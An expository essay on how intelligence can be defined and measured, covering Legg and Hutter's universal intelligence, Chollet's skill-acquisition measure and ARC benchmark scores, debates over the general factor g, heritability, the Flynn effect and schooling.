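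In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how large the effect can be. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action brings either the maximum reward for ever or no reward at all. They then give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight and leave 0.1 per cent for all the others. Every agent therefore scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. The formula allows these weights because some reference machine produces them and every environment still has a weight above zero.

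They also prove that, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum. AIXI can come close to the minimum, because it uses a reference machine to decide which environments are likely before it has any experience. A badly chosen machine makes AIXI expect that departing from some fixed routine will permanently end all reward. As long as the routine gives a little reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers the mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with prediction, where changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors. A predictor sees what happens next even when it predicts badly, but an agent never sees the results of actions it doesn't take.

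Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". That seems a little strong, since they also call their rigged machines unnatural, and their proofs don't show that ordinary machines rate ordinary agents differently. But nobody has found a principled way to exclude the unnatural ones. Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another proposal is to allow only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

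Dominance doesn't solve the problem either if the list of environments includes every computable one, because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another on that list. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice forever and gives the other agent nothing. A superintelligence would do worse than a much less intelligent agent in an environment that rewards that agent's mistakes. Agent C's lead therefore holds only on a limited list of environments.

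### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems of 1997 show that any two algorithms that search for good solutions do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counting equally. To illustrate with prediction, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. If all eight strings are equally likely, the third digit is 0 half the time whatever the first two are, so a program that predicts 0 after 00 does as well on average as one that predicts 1.

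Some critics argue that the theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that their formula doesn't count all problems equally, so the theorems don't apply to it. This is correct, but it also shows how much their measure depends on the weights it gives to problems. The theorems rule out ranking agents without assumptions about which problems matter or are likely to arise. They don't imply that all agents are equally good at the problems that do arise, because the world has regularities that an agent can learn. They therefore don't limit how far a machine could surpass people at physics or engineering.

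### Is there a highest possible score?

For a fixed reference machine, the maximum value of Υ is AIXI's score. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers whether this maximum rules out an intelligence explosion. It would in a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, because perfect play is easy to learn and extra speed can't improve on it. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it takes far too much computation, so programs can only get closer to it.

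Suppose that perfect chess has an intelligence of 1, and that the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. Progress is steady and stops at 1. But someone could instead report 1/(1 − I), where I is the intelligence on the original scale. Programs at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Like Chalmers's logarithmic example, this changes how the growth looks without changing any of the programs. Hutter prefers the original scale because a program at 0.999 doesn't seem enormously better than one at 0.99, and he doubts that the infinite score would reflect a real explosion.

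Hutter adds that tiny advantages near the maximum might still decide which agents survive or gain power, as split seconds decide races, though he admits the analogy is weak. The maximum also matters little in practice if people are far below it. He thinks they probably are, because people are more intelligent than dogs, dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good reason for the series to end with people. But he can't rule out that people are already close to the maximum. In that case, machines could surpass them only in speed and available information, and people could follow what the machines do by watching a recording in slow motion.

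*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that even an optimal reasoner would not know everything or be able to do everything, and that an intelligence explosion might level off well below an optimal reasoner's level. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels of intelligence.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Legg and Hutter score an agent by what it achieves, regardless of how. They accept that a gigantic look-up table of correct answers would count as highly intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects that developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His examples include OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found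 reliable ways to win.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, his measure is the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system performs after training, and value is how much the evaluator cares about that task. Priors are the fraction of a solution already present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution the system still has to work out when it starts from its built-in knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly, so it is zero if those are enough.

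Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.3 units of experience and the other needs 0.9. Leaving out value and skill, which are the same for both, the first scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25 and the second scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. Legg and Hutter's measure might rate them about equally, especially if most of the training took place before the test.

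This definition separates intelligence from the abilities that most forecasts are about. Chollet attributes intelligence to the process that produces a skilled program and regards the program as a product of intelligence, much as Drexler separates learning from doing. A machine that outperformed people in every field after absorbing vast amounts of data would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but it might be less intelligent than a child by Chollet's. What such a machine could invent or destroy would depend mostly on its skills, though efficiency would matter more when it faced something new and had little data. Legg and Hutter had already rejected a related requirement, that an intelligent system should use few computing resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.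 *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that such learning is one sign of it.

Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale for all agents. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, but no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. Human minds are specialised too. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when psychologists asked people for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow. Chollet would therefore compare two systems only if both can learn the same tasks to the same level, and preferably if they start with similar knowledge. He calls the choice of which tasks to value "entirely subjective". His measure still produces a single number, but only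 for a stated set of tasks and values.

Chollet's formula depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. As a practical substitute, he created ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid and the correct output, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge of objects, numbers, geometry and goals. Some are kept secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

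AI systems have improved quickly on the later versions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top competition score on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026. The third version consists of interactive games with no stated rules or goals, which makes it closer to Legg and Hutter's environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation that runs the tests reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward selected notes. An October 2026 article by EconoTimes adds that the same model reached 99.9 per cent with a different set-up, called a "Provider Adapter". Each score therefore reflects both the model and the software around it.

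None of these scores was calculated with Chollet's formula. The formula divides by what a system knew beforehand and what it learned in training, and nobody has measured either for a large language model. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* instead plots scores against the cost of each task, which measures a kind of efficiency in terms of money rather than information.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) say they think the search for a single number is misguided. They ask readers to imagine an evaluator who divides thinking into types of task, weights each type and combines a system's results into an overall score, perhaps with a penalty for serious incompetence at something important. For any such scoring method, they argue, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives the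 same system a very different score. Listing every possible goal and environment doesn't help, because there is no neutral way to divide them into types or weight them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike the human one. It may be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, or combine brilliant work with absurd mistakes in the same domain. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways no person would notice. Later experiments suggested that such programs respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that one bizarre failure is weak evidence of a system's overall ability,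 and so is a high score on an IQ test.

OpenAI described a possible case of uneven ability in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored poorly on ARC's two-dimensional puzzle games. The score tripled when OpenAI let the model retain its earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can keep working. The test conditions therefore explain part of the contrast between the proof and the low score.

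A more radical criticism is that scores in different environments can't be added. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) note that Legg and Hutter's formula assumes that they can be. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A pluralist, in their terms, says that animals in the two places are solving different problems, so neither is the better navigator. But Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

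Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no set of weights is uniquely correct, but some rankings don't depend on finding one. Agent C comes first under any weights, and a system that is better in almost every environment will come first under most. Suppose one system leads another by 0.3 in most environments and trails by 0.6 in the rest. It leads overall if the environments where it trails have less than a third of the total weight. Someone who denies that it is more intelligent has to explain why those few environments deserve so much weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar judgement when they call chess programs and self-driving cars narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

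They also predict that AI will keep an uneven profile, and that a system that outperforms people at virtually everything is much less likely. Their argument about weights does not establish this, because a machine could have a very strange profile and still be above the human level on every ability that people care about. Whether AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others is an empirical question.

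Two sets of weights can also rank two systems in the same order but give different gaps between them. In the table, C beats B by 0.35 under the first set of weights and by 0.15 under the second. Chalmers defines AI++ by the size of a gap, so whether a machine qualifies could depend on the weights.

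## Is human intelligence a single ability?

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what causes the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. They measure it with correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that correlations between mental tests are overwhelmingly positive across test batteries, populations and cultures. Kovacs and Conway (2016) reject the usual explanation for this pattern but still call it the most replicated result in research on intelligence.

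### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, before anyone had published a modern intelligence test, the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared the age-adjusted exam rankings of boys at a preparatory school. He also tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear, and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. All the rankings correlated positively with one another, even those for pitch and classics, which correlated at 0.66.

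The table shows his correlations for four school subjects. The last column gives each subject's loading, its estimated correlation with a general factor, g.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Loading on g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.77 |

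To find the loadings, assume that a boy's result in each subject depends on g and on something specific to that subject, and that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other. The correlation between two subjects is then the product of their loadings. If c, f and e are the loadings of classics, French and English, the table gives cf = 0.83, ce = 0.78 and fe = 0.67, so

c² = (cf × ce) / fe = (0.83 × 0.78) / 0.67 = 0.97

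Replacing English with mathematics gives 0.87, and replacing French with mathematics gives 0.85. The average of the three is 0.90, so c is about 0.95. Factor analysis similarly finds the loadings that best fit all the tests at once. The four loadings reproduce every correlation in the table to within about 0.03. For example, the correlation between French and mathematics should be 0.86 × 0.77 = 0.66, and the observed figure is 0.67.

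Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of the variance, or spread, in its results that g accounts for. This share is 90 per cent for classics, 59 per cent for mathematics and 72 per cent on average.

Spearman made a bolder claim from a second group, 24 children at a village school. The average correlation between their sensory discrimination and their intelligence, as judged by teachers and other children, was only 0.38. He then corrected for errors of measurement, which raised the figure to about 1, and concluded that the senses shared everything the intellectual abilities had in common. A correction that large depends heavily on estimating the errors accurately, and he had few children to estimate them from. He did say that his law needed far more evidence before anyone accepted it.

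### How much g explains

Spearman expected g to explain all the correlation between performance in any two subjects that differed even slightly. The statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that larger and more varied data sets refuted this. Tests within some groups correlate with each other more strongly than their loadings on g imply, so most psychologists now combine g with several narrower factors.

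The general factor still accounts for much of the variance in intelligence tests. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, put its usual share at 40 to 60 per cent, while Shalizi thinks a third is more typical. Part of the gap may come from the choice of method. Principal component analysis gives a higher figure than factor analysis because it summarises all of the variance, including what is specific to each test, while factor analysis models only the shared part. For ten tests that all correlate at 0.4, principal component analysis gives 46 per cent and factor analysis gives 40 per cent.

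The g from one set of tests is also nearly the same as the g from another. Krakauer cites a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues, who found correlations above 0.95 between the general factors of different batteries. In 2008 Johnson and two colleagues repeated the comparison with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations were again at least 0.95, except for those involving a battery of only four similar puzzles, where the lowest was 0.77. Choosing weights is therefore a much less serious problem for a measure of human intelligence than for one covering every possible agent. When all the tests correlate positively, most reasonable weightings produce similar rankings.

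General ability (g) predicts success at school better than success at work. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and reported in 2007 that g at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with overall achievement in national exams at 16. Ordinary school grades are harder to predict. Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.54 after statistical corrections. For job performance, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's much-cited 1998 estimate was 0.51, but Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual corrections were too large and lowered it to 0.31. At 0.31, people one standard deviation above average in ability tend to be about a third of a standard deviation above average in job performance, and ability accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in performance between workers.

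People can have uneven profiles of ability even when there is a strong general factor. Suppose that ten tests all correlate at 0.5, so that g accounts for half of the variance, and that scores follow a bell curve. For two people picked at random, the chance that one beats the other on all ten tests is 2 in 11, or about 18 per cent. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 1 in 512. Positive correlations therefore make it far more common for one person to beat another on every test, but most pairs can still be ranked only by choosing how much weight to give each test.

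### Separate abilities and hierarchies

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, proposed in the 1930s that intelligence consists of seven separate abilities, including verbal comprehension, skill with numbers and spatial visualisation. He could reach this conclusion from the same kind of data as Spearman because factor analysis doesn't single out one set of factors. Similarly, a navigator can describe a ship's position equally accurately by its distances north and east of a port or by its distances north-east and north-west. Thurstone chose the factors that lined up best with groups of similar tests. But his seven abilities correlated with each other, and he later accepted a general factor above them, as *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (2017) recounts.

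Howard Gardner based his 1983 theory of multiple intelligences on brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others, and on prodigies with a single extraordinary talent. His original list had seven intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal. Brain injuries show that abilities depend on partly separate brain mechanisms, but they don't show that the abilities are unrelated across healthy people. Beth Visser and colleagues tested 200 adults on eight proposed intelligences in 2006. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests mostly shared a general factor, while tests that depended more on movement, the senses or personality had weaker links to it. Spearman's earlier data on schoolboys also count somewhat against Gardner's view, since music correlated with every school subject at 0.5 or more, although the best musician in the school was far from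 the top in his studies.

The usual compromise today is the three-level Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* (2025) describes a version with g at the top, nine broad abilities below it and more than 100 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (mostly acquired knowledge), short-term memory, processing speed and visual-spatial ability. Two people with the same g can therefore differ a great deal in knowledge or speed.

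Conway and colleagues regard this as an excellent model of how test scores correlate but not as a psychological theory, because it doesn't describe what the mind does while solving a problem. Researchers also disagree about how the levels are arranged. In a higher-order model, g affects test scores only through the broad abilities, whereas in a bifactor model it also affects each test directly, alongside them. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports that the bifactor model fit better in more than 90 per cent of comparisons. But bifactor models are more flexible, so a better fit is only modest evidence that they describe the mind more accurately.

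### Thomson's sampling model

From the 1910s Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, argued that a general factor could appear in test scores even if people had no general ability. Suppose that the mind has 1,000 independent elements and that each test draws on a random half of them. A person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in its 500 elements. Any two tests will have about 250 elements in common, so their correlation is

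shared elements / elements in each test = 250 / 500 = 0.5

Every pair of tests correlates at about 0.5, and factor analysis finds a g that accounts for 50 per cent of the variance, which is in the middle of the usual range. Yet a person who is strong in one element is no more likely to be strong in another. With ten tests, only about one element in a thousand contributes to all of them.

When two tests draw on different fractions of the elements, p and q, they correlate at √p × √q. This is a product of two loadings, the pattern that Spearman took as evidence for g. Thomson's model therefore fits the schoolboys' results as well as g does. Classics would draw on 90 per cent of the elements, French on 74, English on 66 and mathematics on 59.

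Thomson's model can also explain why different batteries produce the same g. If two batteries each have ten tests, each sampling half of the elements, their total scores correlate at 10/11, or 0.91. Without the variance specific to individual tests, the two general factors correlate at 1. Johnson's result is therefore good evidence that g is stable, but it doesn't show whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

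Shalizi simulated a version with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 imaginary people. A single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, and the scores passed a standard test of whether one factor was enough. In a thousand repetitions with new random draws, the factor's average share was 29 per cent. He concedes that the model makes g look too strong, since scores from real intelligence tests fail the one-factor test that his simulated scores passed.

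Another weakness of Thomson's model is that he never specified what the elements were. The model also has no place for broad abilities such as spatial skill, because the sampling is random. The obvious way to check it is to see whether the correlations vanish between tests that each tap only one process, but *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) points out that such tests seem impossible to make.

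### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and become correlated because each helps the others to develop. A child who reads well picks up knowledge, for instance, and knowledge makes it easier to reason about new problems. In a simple version with two abilities, each one grows until it reaches its own limit plus a quarter of the other's final level:

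reading = R + ¼ × arithmetic

arithmetic = A + ¼ × reading

A child whose limits, R and A, are both 10 ends up at 13.3 in both reading and arithmetic. If R is 14 instead, reading rises to 17.6 and arithmetic also rises, to 14.4. Across many children whose limits are unrelated and equally variable, final reading and arithmetic levels correlate at about 0.47.

The theory predicts that children who are ahead in one ability will later gain more in another. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found this in 2017 for vocabulary and reasoning, in 785 people aged 14 to 25. More recent results are mixed. In *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (2024), Scherrer, Breit and Preckel reported that fluid reasoning did not significantly predict later gains in crystallised intelligence among 341 German pupils tested twice, a year apart. In 2026 Ren and colleagues reported that associative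 learning and fluid reasoning reinforced each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren tested three times. A comment published the same year, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, reanalysed the study using simulated data and disputed that conclusion.

If abilities strongly reinforced each other, we might expect children who improved in one to improve in others too. In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) tested 425 Greek children and teenagers twice, a year apart. Participants' levels of different abilities correlated at 0.54 on average, but their gains over the year correlated at only 0.15. Much of the first figure came from comparing four-year-olds with teenagers. After the researchers removed the effects of age and gender, the averages fell to about 0.16 and 0.06. These results fit poorly with mutualism,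 and equally poorly with the idea that a single growing capacity lifts every ability at once. They are limited evidence against either view, though, because the tests measured some kinds of gain very unreliably.

### Overlapping processes

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) builds on Thomson's model and specifies the elements, which Thomson did not. In this theory, each test item requires some specific processes, such as spatial or verbal ones, and some executive processes, which control attention and hold a goal in mind. The executive processes produce most of the correlations between tests because many tests draw on them. But no single process is involved in every item, so there is no general ability.

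The theory's other main idea is that executive processes act as a bottleneck. Strength in one spatial process can offset weakness in another, but strong spatial processes can't make up for weak executive ones. Suppose someone has a 60 per cent chance of meeting a puzzle's executive demand and a 90 per cent chance of meeting its spatial demand. In a simple version of the formula, their chance of solving the puzzle is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent. Even perfect spatial skill would only raise it to 60 per cent.

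The bottleneck explains why abilities correlate less among more able people. Someone with weak executive processes does badly at almost everything, while someone with strong ones is limited mainly by the specific skills each kind of test requires. *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a large new study that found notably weaker links between skills in people of higher overall ability. Whichever theory is right, this pattern means that g describes people least well at the top of the human range, where forecasts of superintelligence begin.

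The theory's weak point is its executive processes. Conway and colleagues admit that the original version treated them as a black box. When they compared a simulation of the theory with three existing sets of data, the results did not match a leading model of executive function. They attribute this mismatch largely to the methods of the earlier studies. Other psychologists who tried to measure executive processes directly have often found only weak links with reasoning, and some found that mental speed predicted it better.

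### A summary or a cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that makes the scores correlate. Statisticians make a similar distinction between formative and reflective variables. A cost-of-living index is formative because it is calculated from the prices of bread, rent and fuel. The temperature of a room is reflective because it causes the readings on all the thermometers in it. Psychological g would be reflective, but Thomson's model, mutualism and process overlap theory all treat g as formative.

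Shalizi argues that factor analysis can't show whether g is a single ability or a combination of many independent elements. If every correlation in a table is positive, the algebra guarantees a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. The share of the variance that this factor accounts for is little better as evidence. He generated a thousand tables of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on average. When he capped the correlations at 0.5, the average was 29 per cent. He adds that heritability doesn't settle the matter either, because a g made up of many independent elements would look heritable if the elements were.

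This is a sound criticism of one argument for psychological g, but the positive correlations still need an explanation. Shalizi suggests that they partly reflect how psychologists design tests, because a new test has to correlate with the old ones before anyone accepts it. Test design can't fully explain the correlations, because Spearman found them before there were IQ tests to imitate, and Thurstone found them between abilities he had set out to separate. Shalizi agrees that almost any collection of mental tests would show them.

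The best-known reply to Shalizi is *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* (2013), by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, who accuses him of leaving out the best evidence for g. Probably the most important point, from a passage by Dalliard quoted in the discussion *g a statistical myth*, is that whether people can be placed on a single scale of intelligence is a separate question from what the brain is like underneath. A school choosing pupils, or an employer choosing staff, can use g without knowing what causes it. Shalizi largely accepts that IQ scores have some predictive value, so the two disagree less about the data than their titles suggest. Some researchers who take g seriously make a similar distinction. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More Than “Just 1 g”?*, write that not every latent factor should be understood as an entity. Geary (2026), in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions*,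 thinks g may be only a summary, and that two people could reach similar scores through different combinations of strengths in the brain.

Forecasters need to pay more attention to causes than a school or an employer does. A prediction that raising general intelligence will improve every ability is a claim about the effects of changing a mind, and a summary of existing differences doesn't support it. In Shalizi's example, the main factor in data on different car models is overall size, which goes with a longer body, more horsepower and a higher price, but lengthening a car doesn't make its engine more powerful. If g is a single cause, improving it should improve everything that depends on it. If Thomson was right, improving one element would help only the tests that use it, and raising g substantially would mean improving hundreds of elements.

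### One mind, many minds and other species

A factor that describes differences between people may not describe how abilities vary within one person. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) gave 101 young adults nine tests of memory and mental speed on about 100 separate days. Across people, the usual general factor appeared. The researchers then examined whether each person's good days on one test were also good days on the others. Here the general factor was much weaker, especially once they removed the effects of practice. For almost all the tests, correlations between people did not help predict these daily changes. Correlations between people therefore can't show how an individual mind is organised. The result doesn't rule out a single cause of the differences between people, because a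 stable feature of the brain could make one person better than another at everything without changing from day to day.

The general factor, g, describes how test scores correlate across a population, not how general any one mind is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) calls g "populational" for this reason. Correlations require differences between individuals, so a million identical copies of one brilliant mind would have no g, apart from random variation in their performance. If everyone's score on every test rose by ten points, the correlations and loadings would stay the same. The level of ability and the strength of g can also move in opposite directions. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that test scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the positive manifold weakened.

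Biologists have found general factors in other animals too. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) lists reports of g in mice, dogs, non-human primates and some birds, typically accounting for around 40 per cent of the variance, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) adds pigeons. These findings make it less likely that g is just a by-product of schooling or of the way people write IQ tests, but they don't show that it has the same cause in every species. The 2018 paper mentions the possibility that animals succeed across many tests mainly through associative learning, while people more often work out rules. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) treats the common factor it found in dogs as only a statistical construct until further tests support it.

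Comparing species requires different evidence. Researchers can look for a factor across species by testing whether those that do well on one task also do well on others. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009) warns, however, that such correlations may not come from shared mental mechanisms. Some species also excel at one thing, such as Clark's nutcrackers, which can remember thousands of places where they have hidden seeds. Few people could match them.

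Separate studies of g within each species do not provide a common scale for comparing species. Researchers usually set the average score in their sample to zero, so an average pigeon and an average person both have a g of zero. Yudkowsky's line from the mouse through the chimpanzee to Einstein therefore needs other evidence, as does any extension of it to machines. Finding a strong general factor in AI systems' scores would not by itself justify placing them on that line.

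## Is intelligence a fixed capacity?

Many early writers on intelligence thought that each person is born with a fixed amount of it. In 1869 the English scientist Francis Galton argued that training soon brings a student, like an athlete, to an inborn limit. Cyril Burt, a British psychologist, later compared a child's capacity to a pint jug, which can't hold more than a pint of milk.

Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who created the first modern intelligence test with Théodore Simon in 1905, rejected the view that intelligence is a fixed quantity. In *Les idées modernes sur les enfants* (1909), he called it a "brutal pessimism" with no basis. He cited a learner who went from typing 300 words an hour to 1,100 after practising for an hour on each of 56 days. Binet thought that intelligence was a combination of many small functions, such as attention and memory, and that people could become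 more intelligent by improving all of them through practice.

Binet also described special classes for children who were far behind at school. By his estimate, a class could go from three years behind to two in a single year, covering two years' work in that time. Critics could object that the children had gained knowledge rather than intelligence. Binet replied that the two are very hard to separate, and that the children had become better at learning, which he said is what intelligence means in a pupil. His evidence is weaker than he thought, because he had no comparison group and children chosen for doing badly tend to do somewhat better later anyway.

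Binet accepted that everyone eventually reaches a limit, which varies between people and between each person's abilities. But people may be well below their limits, so these limits do not determine how intelligent they are now.

### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. In 2010, Claire Haworth and colleagues combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins and estimated that the heritability of general mental ability was 41 per cent at age nine and 66 per cent at 17.

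A highly heritable trait can still change. Suppose that test scores in some country have a variance of 225 (a standard deviation of 15), with genetic differences accounting for 180 and environmental differences for 45. Heritability is then 180/225, or 80 per cent. If better schools raise every child's score by ten points, the differences between children stay the same, so heritability is still 80 per cent. If the government instead gave all children identical environments, the environmental variance would disappear and heritability would rise to 100 per cent without any change in their genes.

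A heritability of 80 per cent limits how much existing differences in environment can explain. The effects of those differences have a standard deviation of √45, or 6.7 IQ points, so moving a child from an average environment to one of the best 2 or 3 per cent would add about 13 points. But heritability doesn't show what effect an environment, a drug or a teaching method would have if nobody in the country has experienced it.

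### The Flynn effect and its reversal

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, according to two large meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of others) cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. The rise is easy to miss because test publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, documented it in the 1980s by comparing the scores of people who had taken both an old and a new edition. They scored higher on the old one because it compared them with an earlier population.

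A gain of three points a decade is hard to reconcile with high heritability. In the imaginary country, a rise of 30 points in a century would require the average environment to improve by 30/6.7, or about 4.5 standard deviations. An average childhood now would have to be better than almost any childhood a hundred years ago. William Dickens and Flynn offered a solution in 2001. A child with a slight genetic advantage in reading may enjoy books, read more and join a class of keen readers. Twin studies attribute the child's whole lead to genes, including the part that came from the books and classmates. Environments can therefore have much stronger effects than the heritability figure suggests.

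Scores have since fallen in several countries. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied Norway, where nearly all young men took the same kind of test for military service. Among men born from 1962 to 1991, the average score rose until the 1975 birth year and then declined. Some researchers had blamed such declines on less able parents having more children. That would lower the average by changing the mix of families, but it wouldn't make younger brothers score lower than older ones, because birth order doesn't affect which genes a child inherits. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found both the rise and the fall when they compared brothers, after adjusting for birth order and missing scores. This points to the environment but doesn't identify which part of it changed, as Bratsberg explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*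 (2019).

Changes in test scores may partly reflect the test itself. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review, mentions outdated vocabulary items and young people's reliance on digital tools for arithmetic. It also cites a recent study that attributed changes in Norwegian scores mostly to the tests' properties and to people specialising in different abilities.

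Similar doubts apply to the earlier gains. Flynn calculated that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 points on a test that asks how two things are alike, but only two to four points on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge. A child in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas the answer that earns points on the test is that both are mammals. Flynn thought people had become used to classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases.

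If g itself had risen, the tests with the highest loadings on g should have shown the largest gains. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier found the opposite in a 2013 meta-analysis, with a correlation of −0.38 between loadings and gains. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues had tested the idea more directly in 2004. In all five of their data sets, people with the same underlying abilities would get different scores depending on when they were born. These results fit the Austrian data described earlier, in which scores rose as the positive manifold weakened. They count against a rise in a single underlying capacity, but the gains in particular kinds of reasoning could still be real and useful.

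### Schooling

People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, partly because high scorers stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled studies of 615,812 people in total that used three ways of separating cause from effect.

| Comparison | IQ points per extra year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with more or less education, allowing for their scores on an earlier test | 1.2 | The earlier test captures existing differences only partly |
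| People affected or unaffected by a law that lengthened schooling | 2.1 | Mainly covers pupils who would have left early |
| Children born just before or after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | No study followed the children into adulthood |

Norway provides a good example of the second design. Its government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, starting at different times in different districts. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway estimated that each extra year of schooling raised men's IQ scores at about age 19 by 3.7 points.

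The first design gives the least secure result. Suppose two pupils get the same score at 11, but one was unlucky on the day and is actually the more able. That pupil is more likely to go to university and to score higher later, and the researcher will credit the university with the difference. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* found a smaller benefit from higher education after correcting for this. The first design's estimated gain also fell from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83, though the studies of new laws showed no such decline.

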